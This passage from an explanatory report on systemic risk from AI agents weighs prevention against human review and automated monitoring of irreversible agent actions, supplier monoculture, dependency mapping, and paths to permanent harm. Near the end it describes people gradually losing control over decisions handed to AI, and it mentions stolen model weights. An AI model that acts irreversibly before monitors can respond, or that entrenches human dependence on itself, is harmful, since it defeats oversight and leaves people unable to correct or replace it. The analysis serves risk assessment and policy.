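The hypothetical firm will accept a loss of only $2,500, and no amount of review reduces the loss. This follows from the assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review can sometimes stop it, review can partly replace prevention.

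Their own figures can be used to work out how good the review would have to be. Most irreversible actions in the simulation cost well over $50,000, so the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions was about $148,000. Review that stopped a given share of these actions would reduce the loss by the same share. To meet the $2,500 limit, it would have to stop more than 98% of them:

$$1 - \frac{2{,}500}{148{,}000} \approx 0.983$$

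Human reviewers are unlikely to be that reliable, so this firm would still need prevention. A firm that could accept a loss of $15,000 might manage with review that caught nine in ten.

A later result extends the conclusion to automatic monitoring of any speed by assuming that the irreversible act takes no time. This is nearly true of password theft, since malware can send out a stolen password in an instant. When PyPI removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM, it protected people who had not yet installed them but could not recover passwords already sent.

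The assumption fits less well when the harm builds up over many acts. Each transfer out of Binance's wallets was hard to reverse, but the withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, so a monitor that stopped them after ten minutes could have saved much of the money. Copying a large model over a deliberately slow connection can take more than a day, which also gives staff time to react.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can work if the act takes longer than detection and response. They count a deliberate delay, such as a waiting period before a payment becomes final, as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on how they define prevention. A one-hour delay achieves nothing if nobody checks the payment during that hour, so a company needs both delay and monitoring.

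They also warn that better detection may push attackers towards methods it can't catch. That result assumes attackers always put in the same total effort. If some gave up instead, detection would reduce both kinds of attack.

### The argument about monoculture

People worried about shared software long before AI agents existed. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers dangerously alike. A malicious program that exploited one flaw in Windows could spread to most of them, just as one disease can destroy the harvest of farmers who all plant the same crop.

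Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can be harmful even when nothing breaks. In their model, two firms hire from the same candidates, and each can use either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. Each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does. But if both use it, the second firm to choose has to take the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes, instead of getting an independent ranking from a separate evaluator. Under some conditions, the two firms together hire weaker candidates than if neither had used the algorithm.

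A backup supplier wouldn't solve this problem, because the algorithm is working as intended. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a similar danger with language models, where a bias in one popular model could affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. They add that models from different developers may also fail together if they have similar training data or designs. Counting suppliers can therefore overstate how varied the models are.

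The opposing argument is that a few well-defended suppliers can be safer than many weak ones. A large supplier can afford round-the-clock security staff and fix a flaw for all its customers at once. The table compares three ways of serving 1,000 firms, using invented failure rates and assuming that separate systems fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that each system fails in a year | Average number of firms affected per year | Chance that all 1,000 are affected in one year |
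|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm runs its own system | 5% | 50 | Practically zero |
| Ten suppliers with 100 customers each | 1% | 10 | Practically zero |
| One supplier | 0.5% | 5 | 0.5% |

On average, separate systems would produce about 10,000 firm failures over 200 years and a single supplier about 1,000, probably all in one year. The single supplier is worse only if a failure does more than ten times as much damage when every other firm fails too. This could be true of payments, because banks depend on money from each other. It is less likely for stolen customer lists, since one firm's loss barely affects another's.

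Having ten suppliers seems a good compromise if their failures are independent, because two or more would then fail in the same year only about once in 230 years. But if all ten use the same flawed component, they may fail together like a single supplier while having weaker security than one large company could afford. Customers would benefit most from several well-defended suppliers that don't share important components.

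### What a dependency map would need

To choose between these arrangements, a regulator would need real numbers in place of the invented ones, starting with who uses each component, for what, and how long they could manage without it. Insurers have a strong financial reason to collect this information, but Trout and colleagues describe the risk from AI agents as largely unpriced and invisible. Most of it is in "silent coverage", meaning older policies that weren't written with AI in mind but may have to pay for AI losses. An insurer could therefore be unaware that hundreds of its customers rely on the same model.

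Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track AI use across all their policies and work with model providers to measure it. A useful map of dependence needs information from both providers and their customers. A provider can easily count a customer's requests, but it can't tell whether they support a payment system or summarise meetings. The customer knows this but may not know which suppliers the provider relies on.

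Indirect dependencies are harder to find. A company that never chose LiteLLM, for example, may have installed it along with another tool. A software bill of materials, which lists the packages inside a program, can reveal this, but it may not show which outside services the program contacts or which cloud those services run on. If a bank has 30 suppliers and each of them has 30 of its own, the bank has up to 900 second-level suppliers and may have no contract with any of them.

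Confidential contracts hide other connections. Two model providers may look independent because neither has disclosed that it rents computers from the same company. A regulator could require suppliers to reveal such contracts privately and then publish only totals, such as the share of large banks that depend on one data centre. Publishing the full map would help attackers find the supplier whose failure would do the most damage. The regulator would also have to protect its own copy and update it often, since a company with a gateway can change model providers in minutes.

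Even a perfect map wouldn't show how likely a shared failure is. A supplier with a 1% chance of total failure each year has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. It would take about 300 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1%. Past attacks may also be misleading. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most come from criminals seeking profit, who may avoid a heavily defended supplier that a hostile government would attack.

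Regulators can use a map without knowing these probabilities. They can assume a particular supplier has failed, trace which services would stop, and ask whether the affected firms have planned for that failure.

### From widespread disruption to permanent harm

Harm can be irreversible without being very large. A typical irreversible action in the simulation by Nagaraj and Lee is a payment of about $80,000, a loss many firms would survive. A claim of permanent harm to civilisation needs much more evidence.

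Sienicki and Sienicki break that claim into steps. A failure or misuse of AI would have to cause serious effects in the real world, spread widely and continue despite attempts to stop it. It would then have to become a catastrophe for civilisation and defeat efforts to survive or recover. Some steps could happen together, but each needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

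The mathematical results on common shocks and networks mainly concern how harm spreads. They can help estimate whether 1,000 firms will fail together, but not whether those firms will be working again the next day. Most services were working again the day after the AWS and Cloudflare outages in 2025. During those outages, engineers still had working equipment, electricity and ways to talk to each other.

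For a collapse to be permanent, those means of recovery would have to fail too, and shared dependence could contribute to that. If power companies, telephone networks and equipment makers all relied on the same failed AI supplier, each might be unable to help the others restart. Manual controls and independent communications would make this much less likely. A permanent collapse would still not necessarily cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone.

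Stolen model weights could lead to catastrophe without any outage, for example if the thief used the model to help develop a biological weapon. The harm would then depend much more on what the model could do and how well governments and hospitals responded than on how many firms shared a supplier.

People could also lose control permanently without a sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could gradually hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence over them, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. Reliance on a few suppliers could make the last step more likely by leaving people with fewer alternatives. People who delegate decisions may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the laws that govern it, so delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment. Governments could test part of this ability by having a department work without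 its AI supplier for a month and recording which decisions its staff could no longer make.
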